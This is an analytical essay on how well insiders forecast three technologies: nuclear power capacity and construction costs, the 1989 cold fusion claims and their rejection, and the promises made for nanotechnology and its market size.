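The table compares this forecast and several others with the capacity in operation. The AEC's 1972 figure comes from Gielecki and Hewlett, and the two 1974 figures come from Goodman and Krymm. The 1980 forecast comes from Krymm and Charpentier, in *Nuclear Power Development*. World capacity in 2000 was 351 GW. For the United States, I use Bodanski's (2004) figure of 98 GW for late 2003, from *Nuclear Power Development*. US capacity was almost the same in 1994.

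| Forecast | Area | Expected in 2000 (GW) | Built (GW) | Expected ÷ built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEC, 1972 | United States | 825 to 1,500 | 98 | 8.4 to 15.3 |
| AEC, December 1974 | United States | 850 to 1,400 | 98 | 8.7 to 14.3 |
| AEC, December 1974 | World | 2,450 to 3,950 | 351 | 7.0 to 11.3 |
| IAEA, September 1974 | World | 3,600 (likely), 5,300 (maximum) | 351 | 10.3, 15.1 |
| IAEA, 1980 | World | 1,030 to 1,650 | 351 | 2.9 to 4.7 |

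All of these forecasts were too high, which is optimistic bias. The ranges were also far too narrow, since even the AEC's lowest figures for 2000 were at least seven times the outcome.

The reference case probably seemed moderate to the people who made it. World capacity had grown by about 36 per cent a year between 1970 and 1975. To get from 92 GW in 1975 to 3,600 GW in 2000 requires annual growth of

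$$g = \left(\frac{3600}{92}\right)^{1/25} - 1 \approx 0.16,$$

or 16 per cent, less than half the recent rate. The growth needed to reach the actual figure of 351 GW was 5.5 per cent. Over 25 years, the difference between 16 and 5.5 per cent compounds into a factor of ten.

Forecasters revised their numbers downwards, but slowly. According to the Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the AEC's successor cut the low forecast for American nuclear capacity in 2000 from 850 GW to 625 GW in 1975. By 1979 the GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, was using a figure of 340 GW, based on government expectations from before the Three Mile Island accident that March. The GAO also estimated that capacity would reach 152 GW by the early 1990s if the government issued no more construction permits and utilities finished only the plants that already had one. The country had 99 GW in 1994, so even the forecast that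 assumed no new permits was about 50% too high. Utilities had abandoned many plants they already had permission to build.

### Why the plants cost so much more than expected

The Energy Information Administration's *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs* (1986) compares estimated and actual costs for 75 American plants begun between 1966 and 1977. It uses "overnight" cost, which is what a plant would cost if built in a single night at 1982 prices. This measure excludes interest and inflation, so neither can explain the overruns in the table.

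| Construction began | Plants | Cost expected at start ($ per kilowatt) | Final cost | Final ÷ expected | Months expected | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 11 | 298 | 623 | 2.1 | 52 | 91 |
| 1968–69 | 26 | 361 | 1,062 | 2.9 | 55 | 107 |
| 1970–71 | 12 | 404 | 1,407 | 3.5 | 59 | 132 |
| 1972–73 | 7 | 594 | 1,891 | 3.2 | 65 | 131 |
| 1974–75 | 14 | 615 | 2,346 | 3.8 | 68 | 132 |
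| 1976–77 | 5 | 794 | 2,132 | 2.7 | 74 | 112 |

The trouble began in the 1960s, when Westinghouse and General Electric offered "turnkey" plants, finished power stations sold at a fixed price with the manufacturer absorbing any overrun. The manufacturers lost money on them. Gielecki and Hewlett describe the extra costs as unanticipated, so the companies had apparently misjudged their own product and weren't only misleading their customers. Utilities, however, saw only the price. *Nuclear Plant Costs*, from the American Nuclear Society, describes how utilities became confident enough to order plants on their own account and hire engineers and builders separately. They thus took on the risk of overruns while relying on prices that had never covered the manufacturers' costs.

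By 1970 complete cost records existed for only five plants of more than 500 megawatts. Utilities nevertheless ordered an average of 23 units a year between 1965 and 1973. The 66 power reactors operating around the world in 1965 averaged about 108 megawatts each, while the 52 ordered in 1974 averaged more than 1,000. Designers expected larger plants to cost less per unit of output. The Energy Information Administration found that a plant 25 per cent larger did cost about 12 per cent less per kilowatt for a given construction time. But it typically took 18 per cent longer to build, which was associated with a 22 per cent increase in cost. The combined effect made the larger plant about 7 per cent more expensive per kilowatt ($0.88 \times 1.22 \approx 1.07$).

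Safety rules were changing at the same time, particularly after accidents at Browns Ferry in 1975 and Three Mile Island in 1979. A plant that takes eleven years to build is exposed to more new rules than one that takes five, and crews may have to tear out and redo finished work. Long projects also suffered from idle workers, poor morale and repeated hiring. The Energy Information Administration could not separate the effect of regulation from that of bad management, but it found that utilities which managed construction themselves built plants for about 35 per cent less than those that hired an outside manager, and that they got better with practice. Both groups had the same regulator, so regulation alone can't explain what the plants cost.

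High interest rates contributed less to the rising cost of nuclear plants than people often suppose. The real cost of a plant, including finance, rose from about $700 per kilowatt for those begun in 1966 and 1967 to about $3,100 for those begun in 1974 and 1975. Three-quarters of the increase came from using more labour, materials, land and equipment. In five of the years between 1971 and 1981, the real interest rate on construction loans was negative. High rates did raise costs after 1981, mainly for plants begun in the mid-1970s.

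Utilities did learn from experience, but that experience was out of date. They expected the plants they began in 1974 and 1975 to cost $615 per kilowatt, almost exactly what the plants begun in 1966 and 1967, which had only just been finished, had turned out to cost. Because reactors took so long to build, even an estimator who knew the cost of every completed plant would have been using figures from a cheaper era. This delay can't explain all of the error, since utilities' estimates were still about 14 per cent too low on average when a plant was 90 per cent complete.

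The sample also makes the estimates look more accurate than they were. It includes only plants due to open by the end of 1986 and omits plants that were delayed even longer or cancelled. No plant ordered in the United States after 1973 had been completed when Gielecki and Hewlett wrote in 1994.

A 1986 article in Multinational Monitor accused the industry and the government of systematically confusing "expectation with fact" and refusing to admit how badly costs had turned out. Irvin Bupp and Jean-Claude Derian had made much the same charge in *Light Water*, their 1978 history of the reactor business. The turnkey episode fits the charge well, because manufacturers' estimates were circulating as if they were results. But the Multinational Monitor article's main figure, that new plants cost fifteen to twenty times as much as those of the early 1970s, includes inflation and interest. In real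 terms the rise was closer to fourfold. The AEC's own studies also found that coal plants started in 1973 cost roughly three times as much as those started in 1967, before adjusting for inflation, so some of the problems would have affected anyone building a large power station in those years.

The American record may also be unusually bad. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* covers 349 reactors in seven countries and argues that their cost history differs greatly from the usual account. The institute favours nuclear power, but its point about the sample is sound. An estimate that proved too low in the United States might have been reasonable in a country where costs rose more slowly.

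### How much was the fault of slower demand?

Nuclear capacity fell short of expectations partly because plants were expensive and partly because electricity use grew more slowly than forecast. Before the 1973 oil crisis, forecasters expected electricity use in rich countries to keep growing by 7 or 8 per cent a year, as it had for decades. In the United States, it grew by 2.9 per cent a year between 1974 and 1993.

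We can make a rough estimate of how much this mattered. Let $D$ be the demand for electricity and $s$ the nuclear capacity built for each unit of demand, with $f$ for forecast and $a$ for actual. Then

$$\frac{\text{forecast capacity}}{\text{actual capacity}} = \frac{D_f}{D_a} \times \frac{s_f}{s_a}.$$

The AEC's 1972 forecast was between 8 and 15 times too high. Slower growth in demand accounts for a factor of about three, because over the 26 years from 1974 to 2000, growth of 7.5 per cent a year multiplies demand by 6.6, while growth of 2.9 per cent multiplies it by 2.1. That leaves a factor of roughly three to five for everything else, including cost, public opposition and competition from coal.

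Nuclear insiders were not the only ones who overestimated demand. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences compares several models from the early 1970s and finds that they all drastically overestimated American energy use in 2000. The one forecast that came close was meant to illustrate a future powered by renewable energy, not to predict what would probably happen. An informed outsider would therefore most likely have made the same mistake about demand, and only the remaining error, a factor of three to five, could be specific to nuclear power.

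The French government stuck to its nuclear programme, although the demand forecast that justified it was wrong. In 1973 French planners forecast that the country would use 750 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2000, but it used 430, according to figures published by Global Chance. The state utility cancelled none of its reactor orders, and the builders largely delivered the plants they had promised, so France ended up with more nuclear capacity than it needed.

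Some insiders blamed people outside the industry when world orders fell from 52 reactors in 1974 to 9 in 1978. Krymm and Charpentier insisted that economics couldn't explain the drop and attributed it to human and political factors. Their argument was plausible where the alternative was imported oil, which had become very expensive. But American plants begun in the mid-1970s were on course to cost more than three times their estimates, which was a strong economic reason to stop ordering them.

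### Bombs, submarines and power stations

Predictions of an "atomic age" were about weapons as much as electricity, and the disappointing history of power stations is little evidence of whether the predictions about weapons were right. After August 1945, there was no doubt that an atomic bomb could be built. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949, and within a few years both superpowers had moved on to hydrogen bombs. Governments rebuilt their military strategies and alliances around these weapons, and negotiated treaties to limit them.

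We can't be sure how much nuclear weapons changed world politics, because we can't rerun history without them. Many scholars credit the fear of nuclear war with preventing a direct war between the great powers since 1945. Others think the memory of two world wars would have been enough. Still, nuclear weapons could kill most of the population of a large country in an afternoon, so it is hard to call them overrated, and their effects may not be over.

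Submarines are a useful comparison because their reactors are much like those in power stations, and the most common type of commercial reactor grew out of naval designs. A nuclear submarine can stay under water for months, which no diesel boat can do, and navies were prepared to pay for that. An electricity company's customers can't tell a nuclear kilowatt-hour from one made with coal, so its reactors have to compete on price. Nuclear power stations struggled largely because of their cost, while Rickover's submarine reactors succeeded despite being expensive.

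### Nuclear power today and the promise of small reactors

Nuclear power's share of world electricity rose from less than 1 per cent in 1960 to 16 per cent in 1986, stayed near that level for two decades, and has since fallen to about 9 per cent. The reactors run better than the forecasters expected. Goodman and Krymm assumed in their calculations that reactors would produce 70 per cent of their maximum output, but American plants produced a record 89.1 per cent in 2000, according to the Energy Information Administration.

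After the disappointments, at least one forecaster was too pessimistic. The World Nuclear Association's *IEA Scenarios and the Outlook for Nuclear Power* reports that in 2000 the International Energy Agency expected world nuclear capacity to fall to 323 GW by 2020. Capacity has instead grown slightly, and was 377 GW at the end of 2024.

Expectations are rising again. The IAEA raised its forecast in September 2025, and World Nuclear News' *IAEA increases nuclear growth projections* reports that capacity reaches 992 GW by 2050 in the high case. That would require net additions of almost 24 GW a year, far more than the roughly 1 GW a year added between 2000 and 2024 but only about double the 11 GW or so a year added between 1979 and 2000. In the low case, capacity rises by about half. This wide range is at least a more honest forecast than the narrow ranges of the 1970s.

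Much of the new enthusiasm concerns small modular reactors, which usually produce up to 300 megawatts and which manufacturers hope to make largely in factories. Foro Nuclear's *IAEA increases its nuclear growth projections* (2025) puts their share of the new capacity at 24 per cent. In the high case, that share of the net increase alone is nearly 150 GW, or about 500 reactors of 300 megawatts each. Very few of these reactors exist, and most of the designs on offer are small, simple, cheap and quick to build, like Rickover's academic reactors.

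The American overruns do provide an argument for small, factory-made reactors. If large plants lost their savings because they took so long to build, smaller ones that can be built quickly might be cheaper, and a manufacturer that makes dozens of identical units can learn from each. But the 75 plants in the American study were conventional stations built on site, so applying their relation between size and cost to much smaller, factory-made reactors extrapolates beyond the evidence. Utilities in the 1960s also extrapolated beyond their evidence when they concluded that bigger plants would be cheaper.

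## What does the cold fusion affair show about discoverers and their field?

On 23 March 1989 two chemists at the University of Utah, Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, announced a nuclear device that almost certainly never worked. Nuclear power stations, by contrast, did work, though their builders misjudged the cost.

The light nuclei that join in fusion repel each other, so physicists had spent decades trying to force them together at temperatures of millions of degrees. Fleischmann and Pons said they had achieved fusion in a jar of heavy water, which contains deuterium, a form of hydrogen with a neutron as well as a proton in its nucleus. They ran a current through the water between a platinum electrode and a palladium one. The current split the water, and deuterium soaked into the palladium, which absorbs a great deal of hydrogen. They reported more heat than chemical reactions could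 produce and concluded that deuterium nuclei were fusing inside the metal.

*Cold Fusion Research* (1989), a report to the US Department of Energy by its Energy Research Advisory Board, records what Pons, Fleischmann and the University of Utah told the public. The university's press release said the discovery would be "relatively easy to make into a usable technology for generating heat and power". Pons told reporters that a palladium wire gave out about four and a half times the energy he put in, an excess of 350 per cent. The scientific paper published on 10 April reported an excess of between 5 and 111 per cent.

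The cold fusion claim had a discouraging precedent. In the late 1920s two German scientists, Paneth and Peters, reported that hydrogen had turned into helium inside palladium at room temperature. They later acknowledged that their helium had come from the air.

### How a small error can look like extra heat

The claim rested on calorimetry, the measurement of heat. In an open cell like the ones in Utah, the deuterium and oxygen gas bubble away and take chemical energy with them, so the experimenter has to add that energy back. For a current $I$ and a voltage $V$,

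$$P_{\text{excess}} = P_{\text{heat}} + 1.527\,I - VI,$$

where $VI$ is the electrical power going in and $1.527\,I$ is the power leaving in the gas, provided that none of the gas turns back into water first.

A cell running at 5 volts and 1 ampere uses 5 watts, of which 1.53 should leave in the gas and 3.47 should appear as heat. If a fifth of the gas recombines inside the cell, perhaps on a bit of bare metal above the water line, the heat rises by 0.31 watts. An experimenter who assumes no recombination will record an excess of 6 per cent of the input power. Complete recombination would give a false excess of 31 per cent.

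In the original paper, only two of the nine cells showed more excess heat than complete recombination could explain, and those two only slightly. That doesn't prove the gas recombined, and many later groups measured their gas to rule it out. But a closed cell, which is designed to turn all the gas back into water, needs no correction, and most experimenters who used one found no excess heat.

Most groups that reported excess heat calculated it from the temperature difference between the cell and the surrounding water bath, using a conversion factor they measured with a small heater. The factor changes with temperature, but they often treated it as constant. The Energy Research Advisory Board's panel calculated that an error of a few per cent in this factor would invalidate nearly every report of excess heat. It also found no positive report in which the experimenters had run as many control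 cells, with ordinary water or a platinum electrode, as test cells. This was a serious omission because even the proponents said the effect appeared only occasionally.

### The missing neutrons

Fusion leaves products that are much easier to detect than a little extra warmth. When two deuterium nuclei fuse, about half the time they produce helium-3 and a neutron, releasing 3.27 million electronvolts (MeV). The rest of the time they almost always produce tritium, a heavier form of hydrogen, and a proton, releasing 4.03 MeV. The average is 3.65 MeV, or $5.85 \times 10^{-13}$ joules. One watt is one joule per second, so one watt of fusion requires

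$$\frac{1}{5.85 \times 10^{-13}} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{12}$$

reactions a second. Half of them produce a neutron, which makes nearly a trillion neutrons a second.

At one watt of fusion power, about seven million neutrons would pass through every square centimetre each second at a distance of one metre. A few hours of that without shielding would probably kill a person. *Cold Fusion*, a sympathetic account by the Utah chemist Simons, puts the largest excess power Fleischmann and Pons claimed at 26.8 watts, which would mean more than 20 trillion neutrons a second. The two men reported running cells for over 100 hours and were unharmed.

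Fleischmann and Pons reported some neutrons, but a billion times too few to account for the heat. A journal exchange with a group at MIT then established that even this signal came from a fault in the apparatus. Other scientists at the University of Utah monitored several cells in Pons's laboratory for 67 hours and found no neutrons above the natural background.

Even if palladium somehow pushed every reaction into the tritium branch, the fast tritium nuclei would strike the surrounding deuterium and still produce about 100 million neutrons a second for each watt.

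It was also hard to see why palladium should help. Deuterium nuclei are at least 0.17 nanometres apart in palladium, more than twice the 0.074 nanometres between them in ordinary deuterium gas. The panel calculated that a mass of that gas equal to the Sun's would produce one fusion a year. Palladium would have to raise the rate by 40 to 50 powers of ten to match the claims.

### From confirmation to rejection

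Laboratories around the world started trying to repeat the experiment within hours, since many of them already had the equipment. On 11 April a group at Texas A&M University announced excess energy of 20 to 80 per cent, but it had retracted the result by mid-June. Other groups, at Texas A&M and at Stanford, also reported excess heat and stood by their results.

On 1 May, researchers from Caltech told the American Physical Society that they had found no excess heat. Eight days later, several groups told the Electrochemical Society that they had found some. Chemists led the negative experiments at Caltech and MIT, so the dispute was not simply between physicists and chemists.

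Meanwhile, the university's leaders were asking for money. Its president, Chase Peterson, thought Congress should contribute $25 million to $40 million towards a $100 million cold fusion institute, according to Physics Today. A congressman persuaded a subcommittee to move $5 million from conventional fusion research to cold fusion, but the full committee refused. Pons said he and Fleischmann had spent five years and $100,000 of their own money on the idea, which suggests they believed in it.

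By July the Department of Energy's panel had written in a draft that the evidence was "not persuasive", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Advisers Urge Halting Federal ‘Cold Fusion’ Research*. Utah still opened a National Cold Fusion Institute the following month, which closed in June 1991.

The panel's final report, in November 1989, lists 18 groups with published or submitted results, 5 of which had found excess heat. It also lists 24 sets of unpublished results, 11 of which included excess heat in at least some cells. In total, 16 of the 42 entries were positive. But no group found nearly enough fusion products to account for its heat, and the panel visited six laboratories without seeing a cell that anyone claimed was producing excess heat at the time.

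The panel opposed any special programme but supported modest funding for careful experiments, and it did not claim to have disproved cold fusion. One of its members had taken part in MIT's negative replication, so the panel was not wholly detached, but this doesn't affect the validity of the argument from neutrons.

### The proponents' best case

A small group of researchers continued to work on cold fusion. In 2003 some of them asked the Department of Energy to review the evidence again and presented a more careful argument than the one made in 1989.

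Proponents said that the heat appears only when the palladium holds nearly one deuterium atom for each metal atom. Discover's *What Is Cold Fusion?* describes 1990s experiments in which Michael McKubre's team at SRI International, a California research institute, found heat only above such a threshold. That ratio is hard to reach and maintain, so on this view many of the 1989 failures were to be expected. Proponents also reported helium-4, in amounts consistent with a reaction that releases 23.8 MeV per helium atom. If deuterium fuses into helium-4 and the metal absorbs the energy as heat, the reaction produces no neutrons.

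This is a respectable argument, because it accounts for the failed replications and the missing neutrons, and it predicts a specific waste product. According to the Department of Energy's *Report of the Review of Low Energy Nuclear Reactions* (2004), the 18 scientists who assessed it divided about evenly on whether the cells produced excess power. Two-thirds of those who commented did not find the evidence for nuclear reactions conclusive, one scientist was convinced, and the rest were somewhat convinced.

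The helium evidence was thin. The proponents had detected helium in 5 of 16 cells that reportedly gave excess heat, usually at levels close to the background, and it could have leaked in from the air. In ordinary deuterium fusion, only about one reaction in ten million makes helium-4, and that reaction gives off a powerful gamma ray that nobody had seen in these cells. The loading threshold doesn't clearly separate successes from failures either. In 1989 the panel had found reported ratios of 0.7 to 1.1 deuterium atoms per palladium atom in both positive and negative experiments, though few groups explained how they had measured them.

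Most of the reviewers in 2004, including those who accepted the evidence of excess heat, said that the effect was not repeatable and had not grown in more than a decade. An earlier article, *EPRI News; Update on cold fusion*, had described experiments as reproducible over long periods. None of the reviewers wanted a federal programme, but nearly all thought that agencies should consider good individual proposals.

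### The Google programme and later experiments

In 2015 Google began assembling a group of scientists, eventually about 30, to find out whether the field had dismissed cold fusion too soon. *Google funds cold fusion research* puts the cost at about $10 million. *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (Berlinguette, Munday and colleagues, Nature, 2019) reported that the programme had found no evidence of the effect.

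The chemist Curtis Berlinguette, who took part, still thinks the dismissal may have been premature. He explains in *The Thunderbird Reactor* that nobody has credibly created and thoroughly studied the conditions that are supposed to produce cold fusion, so the proponents' argument about loading remains partly untested. But after more than thirty years, they have not supplied a procedure that other laboratories can follow, and this counts against them.

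In 2025 Berlinguette's laboratory published a different experiment in Nature, which does not vindicate Fleischmann and Pons, though it is easily mistaken for doing so. *Electrochemical loading enhances deuterium fusion rates in a metal target* (Chen, Maiwald and colleagues, 2025) describes firing deuterium ions at a piece of palladium. Some of the ions fused with deuterium already in the metal and produced neutrons, as physicists would expect. The team then used an electrochemical cell to push more deuterium into the palladium from the other side, and the fusion rate rose by 15 per cent.

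Chen and colleagues did not claim that electrolysis alone causes fusion, or that they had found unexplained heat. Nature Asia (2025) gives the output as about a billionth of a watt for 15 watts of input, so the output would have to be about 15 billion times higher to break even. By the arithmetic above, a billionth of a watt corresponds to fewer than a thousand neutrons a second. Chen and colleagues could detect a 15 per cent change in a signal that small, so the neutrons from a whole watt would be very hard to overlook.

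In July 2026, Karahadian, Colborne and colleagues reported a more surprising result in *Enhanced nuclear fusion in the sub-keV energy regime*. They fired much slower deuterium ions at palladium and titanium foils. In theory, fusion should become exponentially rarer as the ions slow down. Instead, the rate levelled off below about 2,000 electronvolts, and at the lowest energies it was more than $10^{18}$ times the theoretical rate for bare nuclei. If other laboratories confirm this, the 1989 panel was too confident that a metal could do little to help fusion.

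It would still be far from cold fusion. The slowest collisions had about 10,000 times the typical energy of atoms at room temperature, and when Karahadian and colleagues ran the electrolysis without the beam, they detected nothing above background. They identified fusion by its ordinary products, which the Utah cells lacked. They write that fusion in solids is not currently relevant to energy production.

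### Who was sure, and who was not

In the spring of 1989, the people most confident in cold fusion were its two discoverers, Fleischmann and Pons, along with their university's administrators and a few politicians. Fleischmann was a distinguished electrochemist and a Fellow of the Royal Society, but he was claiming a nuclear reaction, and experts in nuclear reactions saw almost at once that the numbers were impossible by any known process. The case fits MacKenzie's certainty trough only in part, because Fleischmann and Pons were promoters who had also done the experiments.

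In 1986 and 1987, specialists took only months to accept high-temperature superconductivity, another unexpected discovery that needed only modest equipment, because other laboratories could reproduce it. This suggests they were not simply hostile to surprises. An outsider who knew no physics could have applied the same test to cold fusion in 1989 by ignoring the press conferences and waiting a few months to see whether other laboratories could reproduce the results.

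By the standard set out earlier, cold fusion is evidence of overconfidence in one faction of insiders and of fairly good judgement in the rest. It should not be counted with the reactor forecasts, because Fleischmann and Pons were wrong about feasibility, and a cheap experiment could reveal that within weeks. The reactor builders were wrong about timing and scale, which took decades to become clear. The university's promise that the discovery would be easy to turn into a working technology was a forecast like the reactor builders', but nobody ever had a working cell to test it on.

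## How did the promises made for nanotechnology turn out?

Whether nanotechnology's promoters were right depends largely on which of the word's two meanings they had in mind. Throughout the cold fusion dispute, by contrast, everyone agreed on what Fleischmann and Pons were claiming.

### Two programmes with one name

K. Eric Drexler, then at MIT, brought the word "nanotechnology" into wide use in the 1980s to describe what "molecular assemblers" might do. These imaginary machines would build objects by moving reactive molecules into position with atomic precision. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) summarises the promises in Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*: assemblers would make anything without pollution, let people settle the solar system and bring them close to immortality. Drexler also warned that assemblers able to copy themselves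 could threaten life on Earth.

The US government launched the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI) in 2000 to fund a much broader range of research. The NNI's current definition of nanotechnology, in the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President’s 2026 Budget* (2026), covers the understanding and control of matter between about 1 and 100 nanometres, where materials can behave differently from larger pieces of the same substance. A sheet of paper is about 100,000 nanometres thick. Borup and Konrad's *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy* (2004) calls nanotechnology an "umbrella term" that brought together existing research in physics, chemistry and biochemistry. Some of this work was already used in commercial products. The National Research Council's *Small Wonders, Endless Frontiers* (2002) lists nanoscale iron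 oxide in lipstick, hard coatings on cutting tools and materials in computer disk drives.

Politicians may not have distinguished between the two kinds of nanotechnology. According to an essay in The New Atlantis (2004), lawmakers who discussed nanotechnology's industrial potential were thinking of Drexler's machines, not products such as stain-free trousers. The essay supports Drexler and may exaggerate, but if it is right, hopes for his machines helped to fund work on the more ordinary products. By then Drexler had renamed his goal "molecular manufacturing" to avoid confusion.

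### Drexler and Smalley

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for the discovery of fullerenes, which are cage-shaped carbon molecules. He campaigned for the national programme and credited Drexler's book with starting his interest in the field. But in 2001 he argued in Scientific American that assemblers were physically impossible.

Smalley's "fat fingers" objection was that an assembler would have to control every atom around a chemical reaction, but its manipulators, themselves made of atoms, would not fit in the space. His "sticky fingers" objection was that an atom would bond to the manipulator and stay there.

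Drexler replied in an open letter in 2003 that no one had proposed such fingers. Enzymes do precise chemistry without gripping each atom separately, and so do ribosomes, the structures in cells that build proteins. Atoms in a reacting molecule stay bonded to their neighbours, so a machine needs only to bring whole molecules together in the right position. This was a good answer to the claim that fingers make assemblers impossible, because every living cell does precise chemistry without them.

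Smalley then asked what chemistry an assembler would use. He argued that enzymes work only in water, so an assembler that relied on them could not make steel, silicon crystals or most other materials of modern industry. An assembler that worked without water would need a chemistry that scientists had failed to find for centuries.

Drexler answered that his factories would use "mechanosynthesis" rather than enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together and keep them away from anything else they might react with. He expected such devices to carry out a million or more steps a second, as reliably as a computer's switches. A factory built this way would be very productive, because parts a million times smaller can move a million times as often.

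Smalley was not persuaded. He wrote that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one, and that he had never seen a convincing argument that more than a very few reactions would work reliably. He ended by accusing Drexler and his circle of having "scared our children" with stories of self-copying robots.

Smalley's claim about water was too strong. A National Research Council committee later pointed out that the protein complex that makes oxygen in photosynthesis does not operate in a watery environment. According to the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler wrote in 2004 that he had heard of no scientist willing to endorse the claim. He had co-founded the institute and was not a neutral observer. But Smalley was right to ask how many reactions would work, and Drexler answered with calculations because he had no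 machine to show.

### What the National Research Council concluded

At Congress's request, the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) reviewed whether molecular self-assembly could work as a manufacturing method. In self-assembly, molecules move at random and settle into stable arrangements, as water molecules do when water freezes. The report found that manufacturers were already making materials and simple devices this way.

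Complex objects are harder because simple self-assembly has no way of correcting mistakes. If each part has a probability $p$ of going in wrongly, an object with $n$ parts comes out perfect with probability

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}.$$

With one mistake per million parts, 37 per cent of objects with a million parts would be perfect, but only about one in 22,000 objects with ten million parts would be. Building something as complex as a computer from molecules therefore requires machinery that guides the parts or checks the work, which is what Drexler was proposing.

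The committee neither endorsed Drexler's proposal nor called it impossible. Researchers had used fine probes to remove single hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface, and in 2004 a team had used this method to place single phosphorus atoms in a crystal. But the experiments were slow and difficult, and many of the ideas his factories depended on were still undemonstrated. The committee concluded that the range of reactions such factories could perform, their error rates, their speed and their efficiency "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It recommended funding experiments to test the theory.

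The committee also compared this kind of work with Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space travel by rocket, and with studies of space elevators. About half a century later, engineers proved Tsiolkovsky right, but nobody has built a space elevator, so the comparison could support either side. According to the committee, most scientists and engineers in the field thought it too early to predict what such systems could ultimately do. Drexler's and Smalley's confidence is therefore weak evidence about insiders in general.

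### The trillion-dollar forecasts

Mihail Roco, a National Science Foundation official and a chief architect of the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI), edited a 2001 report with William Bainbridge that forecast a nanotechnology market of $1 trillion a year by 2015. In 2004 the research firm Lux predicted that products containing "emerging" nanotechnology would bring in $2.6 trillion in 2014, or 15 per cent of the world's manufacturing output. Sales of these products were less than $13 billion in 2004, so the forecast required growth of about 70 per cent a year for ten years. A National Research Council committee could not verify the basis for Lux's estimates. Lux later raised its forecast to $3.1 trillion for 2015, according to the American Ceramic Society.

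The NSF's forecast seemed to come true two years early. In February 2014 the agency announced that worldwide revenue from nano-enabled products had grown from $339 billion in 2010 to $731 billion in 2012 and more than $1 trillion in 2013, according to Lab Manager's *Market report on emerging nanotechnology now available*. The figures came from a Lux study partly funded by the NSF and the NNI's coordination office. Eight months earlier, the Congressional Research Service (2013) had told Congress that data on nanotechnology revenues were not available. Even by Lux's own count, its forecast of $2.6 trillion for 2014 was probably too optimistic. Sales had grown by about 47 per cent a year between 2010 and 2012, and at that rate they would have reached roughly $1.5 trillion in 2014.

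All these totals include the full price of any product that contains some nanotechnology. If a carmaker sells a million $25,000 cars, each with $25 worth of nanoparticles in its coating, it has bought $25 million worth of nanoparticles, but the "nanotechnology market" has grown by $25 billion. Forty such models would make a trillion-dollar market out of $1 billion worth of particles. Forecasters who count this way can be right without a revolution, as long as many manufacturers add a little of the material to things people already buy.

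The example is invented, but the ratio is realistic. The consultancy Cientifica, which also published trillion-dollar forecasts, explained that its totals would count the full price of a $100 dose of a drug even if the dose contained only 10 cents' worth of nanomaterial. Nanowerk's *Debunking the trillion dollar nanotechnology market size hype* quotes this explanation and objects that nobody measures the market for pigments by adding up the price of everything coloured. Assembly's *Nanotech Frontiers* reports that Lux itself expected basic nanomaterials to bring in only $13 billion in 2014, which is half of one per cent of its headline figure.

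Lux also supplied the means for a fairer estimate. In 2006 it found that nano-enabled products sold for 11 per cent more than comparable goods, as the news agency UPI reported in *Nano World* (2006). If that premium still applied in 2013, customers who spent $1 trillion on these products paid

$$\$1\text{ trillion} \times \frac{0.11}{1.11} \approx \$99\text{ billion}$$

extra for the nanotechnology. The same trillion dollars of sales would have included perhaps $5 billion of nanomaterials.

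However, the narrowest count can leave out too much. IEEE Spectrum's *Sales Figures for Nanomaterials Constitute Just One Economic Metric of Nanotechnology* defends wider measures, and Lux's Matthew Nordan argued that the economic effect would come from how people used the materials. This argument is reasonable when a product would be useless without its nanoscale component, but much weaker for a car that would have sold nearly as well with ordinary paint.

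Other counts vary widely, as do their definitions. The $26 billion estimate in the table below comes from a market-research report. PR Newswire's *Nanotechnology*, which announced the report, says that some analysts include decades-old products such as the carbon black in tyres. The three American figures come from *Small science, big impact on the U.S. economy* (Kiley, 2023), an article by a contractor for the NNI's coordination office.

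| What the count includes | Place and year | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Full price of products containing emerging nanotechnology | World, 2013 | over $1 trillion |
| Sales of nanotechnology, narrowly defined | World, 2015 (forecast) | $26 billion |
| Firms mainly engaged in nanotechnology research and development | United States, 2017 | $42 billion |
| Selected nanotechnology companies | United States, 2022 | $67 billion to $83 billion |
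| The same companies plus microelectronics and semiconductors | United States, 2022 | $268 billion to $297 billion |

In the last two rows, including one more industry, semiconductors, roughly quadruples the total. The increase comes from a change in what is counted, not from the industry's greater dependence on nanotechnology.

### What arrived and what did not

Computer chips are the largest success that fits the official definition of nanotechnology. In 2006 the newest factories were making circuits with wires 90 nanometres wide, and by 2022 every competitive chip had nanoscale features, according to Kiley. But chipmakers had been shrinking their circuits for decades before the NNI existed and had strong commercial reasons to continue. Their progress is therefore weak evidence that the people who promised a nanotechnology revolution had foreseen something new.

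The messenger RNA vaccines against Covid-19 are a better example. RNA breaks down quickly in the body, so the manufacturers enclosed it in lipid nanoparticles, tiny droplets of fat that protect it and carry it into cells. Without them the vaccines would not have worked. Even these particles, though, are based partly on research that began long before 2000 on fatty capsules for drugs.

Many other uses are less conspicuous, such as harder coatings, better catalysts and the light-emitting crystals called quantum dots in television screens. Some materials, including carbon nanotubes, disappointed their backers. By the mid-2000s, nanotube makers were using at most half of their production capacity.

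Nobody has built a general-purpose assembler. According to Elon University's record of predictions, Drexler wrote in 1993 that trends in miniaturisation pointed to molecular-sized devices around 2015, when a million 1993 supercomputers could fit in a pocket. In 2015 the world's fastest supercomputer filled a hall and was only about half a million times as fast as the fastest of 1993. The economic effects that enthusiasts expected from assemblers are even further away. Works in Progress' *Nanotechnology's spring* calculates that the writer J. Storrs Hall's vision would imply an American economy about 160 times its present size.

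Drexler was clearly wrong about timing, but we still don't know whether his factories are feasible. No one has tried to build one, because no one knows how to make the parts. Cold fusion, by contrast, failed when other laboratories tried it.

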